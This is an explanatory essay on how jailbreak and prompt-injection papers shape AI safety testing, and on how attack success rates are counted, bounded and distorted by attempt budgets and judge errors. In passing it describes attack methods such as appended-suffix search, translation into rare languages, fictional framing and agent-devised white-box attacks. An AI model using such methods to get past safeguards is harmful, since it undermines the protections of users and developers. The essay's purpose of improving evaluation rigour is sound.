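# What evidence an attack paper should meet before it changes how AI systems are tested for safety

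## How attack papers come to shape safety tests

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous. The most familiar safeguard is to train the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that screen what users type and what the model returns. A jailbreak is an input, or a method of producing inputs, that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse.

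In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool, and the user may know nothing about it. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 932 papers on attacks and safety, classifies an attack as a prompt injection if the hostile text comes from an outside source and as a jailbreak if it comes from the user.

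An attack paper is a paper, preprint or report claiming that some method makes an AI system do what its safeguards should prevent. The target model is the model or deployed system on which the method was tried. Laboratories and government institutes use these papers when they test models, so a claim in a preprint can determine whether a model passes.

### From a request to a score

An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for a safety test. It specifies the requests, the attacks, the budget (how many attempts, how much computation and what access an attack gets), the judge that decides whether a response counts as a success, and the pass mark. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into stages: curating the requests, searching for attacks that work, generating the model's responses and judging them.

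As a harmless example, suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that may discuss its detective novels but must never name the culprit. A tester writes 100 requests, each asking who did it in a different novel. The tester sends each request to the chatbot unchanged, then rewritten using each of three published jailbreaks. The tester makes up to five attempts per request with each jailbreak, through the same chat window that readers use. A second language model judges the responses by a written rule that counts an attack as successful only if the response names the right culprit, so a confident wrong answer is a failure. A person checks a sample of the verdicts.

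Suppose the plain requests extract one culprit and the best jailbreak extracts eight. That jailbreak's attack success rate, the share of requests on which it succeeds, is then 8%. The publisher had set a pass mark of 5%, so the chatbot fails. Allowing fifty attempts per request instead of five would probably raise the rate, and a judge that accepted any name would raise it even if the chatbot revealed no more culprits. An attack paper could change this test by supplying a fourth jailbreak, or by giving the tester reason to think that five attempts are too few or that the judge is too lenient.

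### What a paper can claim, and what a tester can do with it

Attack papers make three kinds of claim, often in the same abstract. The most modest is that a failure exists. One transcript in which the chatbot names the murderer is enough to show this, if someone else can confirm that the transcript is genuine and the name is correct.

A claim about how often the failure happens needs a sample of requests that resembles the ones the tester cares about, a stated attack budget, and a judge whose errors are known. A few transcripts cannot support such a claim, however alarming they are.

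A paper needs the most evidence when it claims that one attack is stronger than another, or one model weaker than another. It must compare them using the same requests, budget and judge, with enough requests that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If one jailbreak succeeds on eight requests out of 100 and another on six, the difference is too small to show which is better. Beyer and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluation set-ups sometimes make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. A paper may therefore be right that a safeguard fails but lack the evidence to rank attacks or models.

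An evaluator who has read such a paper has four options, which differ a good deal in what they cost and whom they affect.

1. Note it. The evaluator records the paper, perhaps tries the attack a few times, and leaves the protocol alone.
2. Add the attack to the test suite, the standing collection that the evaluator runs against each new model. By hand, this tends to happen weeks or months after publication; Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had AI agents turn 30 papers into working test modules in about 28 minutes each.
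3. Change a pass mark or a published comparison. The publisher might lower its 5%, or an institute might move a model down a public ranking.
4. Restrict a deployed model, by withdrawing it, switching off a feature or tightening the filters for every user.

Nobody outside the team notices a mistaken note in its files, but a mistaken restriction affects everyone who uses the model, and a mistaken ranking misleads people who will never read the paper it is based on.

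Many attacks reach the test suite through a benchmark, a public package of requests, attacks and scoring rules that different teams share. HarmBench, the best-known benchmark for jailbreaks, combines 18 attack methods with 510 harmful behaviours. But public benchmarks cover a narrow range of attacks. Iyer and colleagues sorted published attacks into 24 categories, based on four attacker aims and six kinds of technique, and checked which categories the benchmarks test. HarmBench and two prompt-injection benchmarks together covered at most six categories, and three further benchmarks added none. None of these six benchmarks includes attacks that slow a service down or run up its computing bill, although one published attack of that type made models generate up to 46 times as much reasoning text. Laboratories' private suites may cover more.

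Benchmarks may be adopted for reasons other than scientific merit. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 LLM safety benchmarks, using citations per day as a measure of adoption. Citations rose with the standing of a benchmark's most prominent author (a correlation of 0.71), and benchmarks with code that ran were cited more than those with no public code. Code quality had no detectable relationship with citations. These are correlations, and prominent authors may do better work. Only 39% of the benchmarks came with code that ran without modification. When two evaluators repaired the same broken code, they repaired it differently, so two teams reporting results on one benchmark may not have run the same test.

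### The supply of papers

Nobody has a full count of attack papers. The most useful series comes from Iyer and colleagues, who took 932 papers from a security database kept by the company Promptfoo and used a language model to extract the attacks from each. The figures below leave out 69 papers in which the language model found no attack on a model in use.

| Half-year | Papers | Attacks claimed as new |
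|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 3 | 11 |
| Late 2023 | 42 | 68 |
| Early 2024 | 74 | 101 |
| Late 2024 | 120 | 142 |
| Early 2025 | 183 | 235 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 259 |
| Early 2026 (to 10 April) | 259 | 357 |

The last row covers about 100 days, or between two and three papers a day. The true number is surely higher. The team identified 26 attack papers in an independent survey's reference list that should have been in the database, but found only eight of them there. If that share held everywhere, the real totals would be about three times those in the table, though 26 papers is a small sample for this estimate.

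The count of new attacks is too high because authors rename and rediscover old ones. GCG, an early method that automatically searches for text to append to a request, appears under 29 different names across 376 papers. An evaluator cannot tell from titles alone whether two papers describe the same attack. Across LLM safety as a whole, Chu and colleagues count nearly 50,000 papers in the two years after ChatGPT's launch.

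Few of these papers go through peer review before people start to use them. All the papers in the Promptfoo set come from arXiv, a free server where researchers post preprints. Its moderators check that a submission fits the subject and has some scholarly value, but they do not referee it. They could hardly do so at the present volume, since the listing *Authors and titles for January 2026* has at least 10,471 entries in computer science alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, give a rough idea of the share that is reviewed. Of the 50 papers they selected on the security of AI agents (models that use tools and act on a user's behalf), 37 were preprints, 10 had appeared at peer-reviewed venues and 3 came from laboratories or project pages. They left out papers on plain jailbreaks, so the proportion there may differ. Their rule was to treat a claim based on a single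 preprint as provisional.

Citation counts are the usual substitute for peer review, but they don't work for new preprints, where evaluators need them most. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) included preprints from before 2025 only if they had at least 20 citations. It dropped that requirement for preprints from January 2025 onwards because they had not had time to be cited.

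The rewards for publishing attack papers help to explain why there are so many. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that an attack paper can often establish its contribution just by identifying a new way to attack a system, and that each newly released model or interface offers another target. It reports that the 15 surveys for which a ratio could be computed cited an average of about 2.2 attack papers for every defence paper, with a range from 0.3 to 5.1. Careful measurement is rewarded less. Chu and colleagues observe that peer review and citation metrics reward benchmark authors for novelty and impact, regardless of the state of their code. Among the 382 other safety papers in their study, most of them about jailbreaks, only 44% had a public repository. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for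 LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe the damage to defence research, where researchers chased target metrics, neglected rigorous evaluation and produced defences most of which later tests showed to be flawed.

AI is now adding to the supply of papers through both the writing and the research. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said that language models make papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results, and it tightened enforcement of its rules on review articles and position papers. The typical attack paper is unaffected because it reports an experiment, but a stricter policy does cover it. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, now risk a year's suspension. This policy catches carelessness, but it does not stop a tidy paper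 that reports a worthless attack success rate.

The research side matters more for testing. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised attack algorithms on their own and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Against one open-weight OpenAI model, the agents' attacks succeeded on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests not used in the search, compared with at most 50% for the existing algorithms. These are "white-box" attacks, which require access to the model's internals, so the result does not directly apply to a commercial chatbot behind a web page. But a record success rate is a weaker reason for attention than it was in 2023, because an agent can now produce one on demand. *Claudini* concludes that anyone proposing a defence should at least test it against this kind of automated search.

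### The case against writing more of them

The security researcher Javier Rando had already argued that the field was producing too many jailbreaks. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a blog post presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, grants that the early papers were valuable. They exposed a real vulnerability by showing that models can stop refusing harmful requests when someone manipulates the input, and the next wave found new ways to exploit it at scale. Rando argues that jailbreaking then became another ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed over accuracy scores. He says the typical paper now takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variant does 5% better.

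Rando judges a new project by whether it will uncover an unknown vulnerability or only a better exploit for a known one. Rando compares this to research on buffer overflows, a flaw that lets an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. After the first famous paper on them, the contributions that counted were defences and fundamentally new forms of exploitation, and academics did not publish hundreds of further examples. By the same standard, a good jailbreak paper would break a system whose makers claim it is robust, or explore a new kind of product or input. Tweaking an old attack to get past the latest patch would not qualify, because patches are already known to leave the underlying weakness in place. Rando also points out that researchers still measure robustness with the original GCG attack and ignore its slightly better successors.

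The survey data are fairly consistent with this account. Iyer and colleagues found 67 distinct attacks under the single heading of GCG, 27 of which the papers presented as new. Across the whole set, about 18% of the attacks that papers mention are new. This is not the share of papers that offer something new, because every paper also mentions older attacks, if only for comparison.

Rando added several replies from colleagues to the post. One was that researchers judge their own impact poorly and tend to believe their paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers have to share the work of selection. Rando accepted this but thought such a post could still prompt some reflection. Another was that incremental papers draw people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agreed, but answered that the same people could do more good on more promising problems.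 The last was that the contest might be working, since deployed systems have become harder to break. Rando attributed most of that improvement to closed products with many components, which protect users but are harder for outsiders to evaluate, and considered worst-case robustness still unsolved.

These arguments concern what conferences should accept, and testers have somewhat different interests. A variant that teaches nothing about why refusal fails may still get past a model whose developer has patched the original attack. If patches leave the weakness in place, as Rando says, this should happen often, and a test suite containing only the original would miss it. That is a reason to run variants, but not to trust their reported success rates. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) values each attack by how much safer a model becomes when its developer uses that attack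 to improve it. In its experiments, an attack's success rate was only weakly related to this value, and the attacks that contributed most individually did not necessarily make the best set.

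## What an attack success rate measures

The success rate in an attack paper depends on the strength of the attack, but just as much on how many attempts the researchers allowed, which requests they chose and how they added up the results. Two attacks of equal strength can therefore have very different rates.

### Counting requests

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the usual definition. A tester has n requests and makes up to K attempts on each. A judge gives every response a 1 for a success or a 0 for a failure. Let sᵢ equal 1 if at least one response to request i earned a 1, and 0 if none did. The attack success rate (ASR) is then

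ASR(K) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The formula divides by the number of requests, however many attempts each one took. In the publisher's test of its detective-novel chatbot, the best jailbreak extracted the culprit in eight of 100 requests, with up to five attempts at each, for a rate of 8%. If the tester always used all five attempts and each of the eight culprits was named only once, then only 8 of the 500 responses, or 1.6%, named a culprit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, while the figure is the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attack achieved.

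Researchers call this way of counting best-of-K. It suits an attacker who can keep trying and will recognise a good answer. A claim that a jailbreak works reliably needs a stricter count. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a success only if ten repeated checks all returned a harmful verdict. Compared with a single check, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack fell from 96% to 80%. The judge's inconsistent verdicts caused the drop, since it vanished when the team removed the randomness from the judge's settings.

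### What extra attempts do to the rate

Suppose that every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The request counts as a success unless every attempt fails, which gives

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

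If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, and 392 attempts do so about 98% of the time. The rate rises only because there are more attempts, since the attack is equally effective on each one.

A paper can legitimately use a large K. Anyone who can write a short script can send a chatbot a thousand messages, so for a system open to the public, the success rate at 1,000 attempts may describe the danger better than the rate at one. Problems arise when a paper doesn't report K or compares rates measured at different values of K.

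The formula also rests on assumptions that often fail. The attempts may hardly differ. As *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out, a hundred attempts with the same prompt, a fixed random seed and no randomness in the model's choice of words amount to little more than one attempt. Attempts may also build on earlier ones, as when an attack uses the model's refusal in writing the next prompt, and p then changes during the search.

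Even when the attempts on each request are independent, the average success rate doesn't determine how many requests repeated attempts will break, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the average success probability across 100 requests is 1% per attempt. If every request has a 1% chance, 90 attempts at each will break about 60 of them. If attempts always succeed on one request and never on the other 99, 90 attempts at each will break only one.

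Real results tend to fall between these extremes. For Anthropic's November 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4.5, the security firm Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections succeeded within one, ten and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high. A likely reason for the overestimate is that the model resisted almost every attempt in some test cases, though attempts that resembled one another would have a similar effect.

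An obvious fix is to estimate p separately for each request, apply the formula to each, and average the results, but this can underestimate the success rate over many attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested this method on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. The predictions were too low by 12 points on average, and never too high. For example, if a request has a true p of 0.005, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts will fail. The tester would then estimate p as zero and predict that no attempt will ever succeed, even though at least one in 1,000 almost certainly would.

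Feng and colleagues treat the requests' success probabilities as draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and fit its two parameters, α and β, to the observed counts. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^−α. If α is 0.4, for instance, making ten times as many attempts reduces that share to about 40% of what it was, so if half the requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, about a fifth will be unbroken after 1,000. Their method cut the average error to under two points. The fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and requests, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again.

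Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts, even though both attacks were given the same number in each comparison. One attack makes random surface changes to the request, and the other uses a trained model to write extra text. The random changes had a lower success rate at one attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other attack.

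Reporting the rate at several budgets avoids much of this. In a test on coding tasks, Anthropic reported rates for a single attempt and for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts to refine the attack. For Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, these were 0.3% and 10.0%, so the first rate alone would make the model look nearly immune.

### The estimate and the quantity it estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues approach the problem through statistics and the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. They begin with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard treatment. These are the survival rates for the patients in the trial, but a doctor wants to know how future patients will fare, and the trial provides only evidence about that. Statisticians call the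 observed figure the estimate and the unknown quantity in the wider population the estimand.

In the same way, an attack success rate is an estimate, and its authors should be able to name the quantity it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues propose doing this with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

1. The success criterion, an exact account of which responses count as undesirable.
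2. The distribution of goals, meaning the whole range of harmful requests that the claim is about and how common each kind is.
3. The conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and information.

For the publisher, a response is undesirable if it correctly names the culprit. The goals are all the ways readers might ask for such a response, and the conditions are five attempts through the ordinary chat window. The publisher cannot test every possible question or have every response judged perfectly, so it uses its 100 requests to represent the goals and its judge to approximate the success criterion.

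Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. For example, two-year survival on one treatment shouldn't be compared with three-year survival on another, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to measure.

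Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, which searches automatically for text to append to a request. For their own method, they took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search and then took a single response.

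A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed about 98% of the time under the first count and 1% of the time under the second. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore poor evidence that the new method is stronger, though it doesn't show that the method is weaker. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 candidates from its 500 search steps worked.

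They also ran an experiment to find out where the high rate came from. Using two sizes of Llama 2, they took 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% at all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, so more requests could succeed at least once in 49 tries. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but for a single response this was mostly untrue.

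An attack success rate can be an invalid measure because of the requests or the judge. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's will make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues found a problem with the requests in a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying would clearly break it for one request, would be borderline for seven and would be plainly allowed for two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on these ten requests is therefore weak evidence of how often the models break the policy.

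They raise a similar objection to comparisons between categories of harm. A model may fail more often on one category because it is weaker there, or because the requests are easier for an attack to succeed on. Comparing failure rates doesn't show which explanation is right unless the requests have been matched for difficulty.

### A ranking that reversed

Nguyen and colleagues show how a change of budget can affect a comparison. They ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, using the same 50 requests throughout. They then retested two of the attacks on one of the models, Vicuna-7B, under different rules. One attack sets the request in a fictional scenario, and the other rephrases it over several rounds.

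| | Fictional scenario | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches, up to 25 responses) |
| Revised rules | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search, up to five responses) |

The rephrasing attack led by 32 points in the first row and trailed by 50 points in the second. Someone who read only one row would add the attack that led in that row to a test suite and leave the other out.

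The experiment cannot show how much of the 82-point swing came from the number of responses. The rephrasing attack went from five searches to one at the same time as it lost most of its responses, and since each rephrasing builds on earlier results, a single search may get stuck where five would not. The revised rules also did not equalise the computation used, because the rephrasing attack calls a model to rewrite and assess its prompts. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once, did not independently check their judge, and do not claim that the same gap would appear again.

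Changing how attacks are measured does not always change their ranking. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the attacks they compared stayed in the same order under their stricter count, even though every success rate fell. But Feng and colleagues saw two attacks swap places when both had more attempts. A reader cannot tell from a single pair of rates whether the ranking would change if the attacks were measured differently.

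### How far chance moves the rate

The rephrasing attack's 64% is 32 successes in 50 requests. Fifty other requests of the same kind would probably have given a different number. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For an observed rate r on n requests, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

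[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 32 out of 50 this gives about 50% to 76%. With 128 successes in 200 requests the rate would again be 64%, but the interval would narrow to about 57% to 70%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many requests.

The simpler textbook interval, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), is unreliable when r is near 0% or 100%, so *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson's interval instead. If an attack fails on all 50 requests, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved the model safe, while Wilson's runs from 0% to about 7%. The publisher could also have used Wilson's interval. Eight successes in 100 give a range of roughly 4% to 15%, which includes the publisher's 5% pass mark, so the chatbot's failure was less certain than it looked.

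The reversal on Vicuna is better supported. Under the original rules, the intervals are about 21% to 46% for the fictional scenario and 50% to 76% for rephrasing. Under the revised rules, they are about 52% to 78% for the fictional scenario and 8% to 29% for rephrasing. The two intervals don't overlap under either set of rules, so the reversal is unlikely to be explained by which requests happened to be sampled.

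These intervals cover only that kind of luck, and strictly they apply only if the requests are a random sample of the kind the claim is about, which benchmark requests rarely are. They also leave out variation between runs. Monteuuis and colleagues repeated attacks with five random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The rate usually varied by no more than 20 points, but for one attack and judge it varied by 50. The evaluation set had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. The researchers advise averaging over at least three seeds. Taking more responses per request does not make up for having few requests, because 100 responses to each of 50 requests still cover only 50 requests.

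Laboratories' reports also use small samples. One test in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts to hijack models that operate a computer. Against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacker succeeded 85.7% of the time without additional safeguards and 92.9% with them. The higher rate with safeguards may come from a single scenario, because every figure in the 200-attempt columns is a multiple of one-fourteenth, which would fit a test with 14 scenarios. With that sample size, the Wilson intervals would be about 60% to 96% without the safeguards and 69% to 99% with them.

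### One configuration or many

Most attacks have settings, such as the template, the number of rounds and the helper model. Authors commonly report the success rate of the combination that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that authors should instead report the whole distribution of success rates across configurations. They ran one attack on the open-weight model Mistral-7B in nine configurations, combining three templates with one, two or three rounds of refinement. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of 100 requests, while the average over all nine was 39.7%. For 88% of the requests, at least one of the three templates succeeded with three rounds.

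Maple and colleagues turn these figures into two measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and average rates, divided by the best. Here it is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. It is zero if every configuration has the same success rate and approaches one if only one configuration works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. A second attack, with 36 configurations, had a best rate of 81% on the same model, an average of 16% and a Union Coverage of 100%. On a version of Llama 3.1, its best rate was 17%, but its Union Coverage was 43%. A defender who blocked only the configuration with the 17% rate would have missed most of the requests the attack could break.

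The best rate matters because an attacker will use whatever works best, and Maple and colleagues agree that it should stay in the paper. But they argue that an attacker can try more than one configuration, and that readers can't tell from the best rate whether the others break different requests. Some papers already show how results vary with the settings, but their tables usually give a rate for each setting without saying which requests succeeded, so readers can't work out how much the successes overlap.

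The paper's case for Union Coverage is stronger than its case for the average. The average depends on the choice of configurations, and many of the 36 configurations never worked on two of the three models. An attacker would drop those after a few tries, and an author could make an attack look more or less consistent by adding or removing them.

Union Coverage is also a best-of-K count, because trying three templates means making three attempts. If the templates had succeeded independently at their separate rates of 53%, 55% and 69%, the union would have been about 93%, above the 88% observed. Running the best template three times might have done just as well. Maple and colleagues used a single search per configuration, so their results cannot separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of extra attempts. They also tested only two attacks, on small open-weight models. The advice to publish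 results for every configuration still holds despite these limitations, since readers need those results to check for either effect.

### What a paper has to state

Some papers need no rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an existence proof, where the aim is to show that a failure can happen or to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. A paper that gives a rate, and above all one that compares rates, has to let readers see what it counted. Drawing on the recommendations of Chouldechova, Nguyen, Maple and their colleagues, such a paper should state:

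- what counts as a success (any response that is not a refusal, a breach of a named policy, or useful help) and which judge applied the rule, with its version and instructions;
- where the requests came from, how the authors selected them, and whether they tuned the attack on the same requests;
- the number of attempts and separate searches per request, the rule for stopping, and any calls to other models that helped to write or choose prompts;
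- what the attacker could see or change, such as the chat window alone, the model's settings or its internals;
- the exact version of the target model, its settings, and any filters around it;
- how the attempts became a rate: any success, success every time, the best single prompt or an average (the label "top-1" is not enough, because some papers use it for any success and others for the best single prompt);
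- the rate for the unchanged requests with the same number of attempts;
- the number of requests and successes, with a confidence interval and the variation between complete runs;
- every configuration the authors tried, including the ones that failed;
- the outcome of every attempt on every request.

The last item lets readers recompute the rate for a smaller budget. Suppose c of the M recorded attempts on a request succeeded. The chance that K attempts picked at random from the M include at least one success is 1 − C(M − c, K)/C(M, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in 100 attempts, ten attempts would include a success about 19% of the time. Averaging this chance over all the requests gives the best-of-ten rate. If the attempts were independent of each other, readers can then compare two papers that used different budgets at the smaller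 budget.

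## Whether the counted successes are real

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always correct. But a judge sometimes counts a response as a success when it gave the attacker no real help (a false positive), and sometimes misses one that did help (a false negative). Even a correct verdict can mislead if the request was harmless or the attack made the answer too poor to use.

### Four kinds of judge

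The simplest way to judge an attack is keyword matching, which counts any response as a success unless it contains a listed refusal phrase such as "I cannot help with that". In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. Keyword matching counted the warning as a success because it contained none of the listed phrases. In their tests, this method also counted every incoherent response as a success.

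A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which responses count as harmful. It doesn't depend on stock phrases, but it can badly misjudge responses unlike its training examples. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a classifier that flagged responses containing only placeholder symbols as harmful, until its authors filtered them out.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, usually with a written scoring guide. These judges can mistake a response on the same topic for an answer to the request. In another example from Davis and colleagues, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices. The response explained how to investigate a hack of one's own cryptocurrency wallet, and the judge counted it as a success.

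People make better judges, but they also make mistakes. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging the quality of dangerous instructions takes considerable expertise. A lay reader may mistake confident nonsense for a working method. Human scoring is also expensive. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, spent $2,500 on human scores for 1,361 responses. With their automated judge, they could run and score a dozen attacks on 313 requests for less than a dollar.

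### Scoring a response

That automated judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with a scoring guide. It decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores zero, as does a vague and unconvincing answer.

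Suppose a reader asks the publisher's chatbot who killed the colonel, and it replies, "I really shouldn't, but watch the clockmaker. He had a key to the study and a debt to hide." The judge might decide that this is not a refusal and rate it 4 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is. These ratings rescale to 0.75 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.625. The original guide sets no pass mark, but both Davis and Nguyen and their colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success, so this response would pass. It would get the same score even if the clockmaker were innocent, because a judge that hasn't read the novel cannot check the answer. The publisher's own rule requires the right culprit, so a wrong answer would not count as a success under that rule.

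Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with people. Five labellers scored each of the 1,361 responses from 0 to 1, and the median served as the true score. The table shows five of the judges. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the people's ranking, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
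|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching tended to rank attacks higher when people rated them lower. The comparison gives StrongREJECT an advantage because the labellers judged how useful each response was to an attacker, which is what the guide was written to measure, while some of the other judges were built to detect harmful content of any kind.

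### The translation attack

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT partly because they could not replicate a published result. A 2023 paper by Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The paper printed the beginning of a response that appeared to contain instructions for making a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the model stopped refusing, but most of its outputs were vacuous or incoherent, and the full responses to the bomb request contained nothing anyone could act on.

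Nguyen and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in 2026, when they translated requests into four languages that are rare in training data. Across 150 combinations of request and model, the attack's success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model using the StrongREJECT guide. The attack ranked first of eight under the first two judges and last under the third. For one target model, the team read the 50 responses that a scoring program had rated most promising. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English.

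The strictest judge may not be the most accurate. The team's fictional-scenario attack scored zero with the trained classifier and 37.3% with a language model using the StrongREJECT guide. The classifier may have missed real help inside the stories, the language model may have counted storytelling as help, or the two may have used different definitions of success. The study's records also don't fully specify which responses each judge received, so the judges may not have assessed the same ones in every case.

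When judges disagree, at least one of them is not accurately measuring what it should. Finding out which one requires reliable labels for individual responses. Reading the translated responses provided some evidence of this kind, but nobody read the responses to the fictional scenarios.

### How a judge's errors change the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of judge errors when each request gets one response. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts by mistake. Out of N responses, αN are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × αN of them. The remaining (1 − α)N are failures, and it counts FPR × (1 − α)N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

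Expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Suppose an attack really works 5% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of real successes but also wrongly flags 15% of failures. The expected measured success rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1875, or about 19%, and only about a quarter of the counted successes are real. False positives inflate the results of weak attacks the most, because weak attacks produce more failures for the judge to mislabel.

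If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

However, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the false positive rate in this example were 12%, the same 19% would imply a true rate of about 9%, and if it were 18%, the true rate would be about 1%.

When a judge's error rates differ between target models, the distortion can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an attack that truly succeeds half the time against each of two models. On the first model, the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16%, so the expected measured success rate is 46%. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the expected measured success rate is 60%. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide the problem, because it is about 80% for both models.

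In one published case, the choice of judge changed which model appeared more vulnerable to an attack. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a judge based on ChatGPT.

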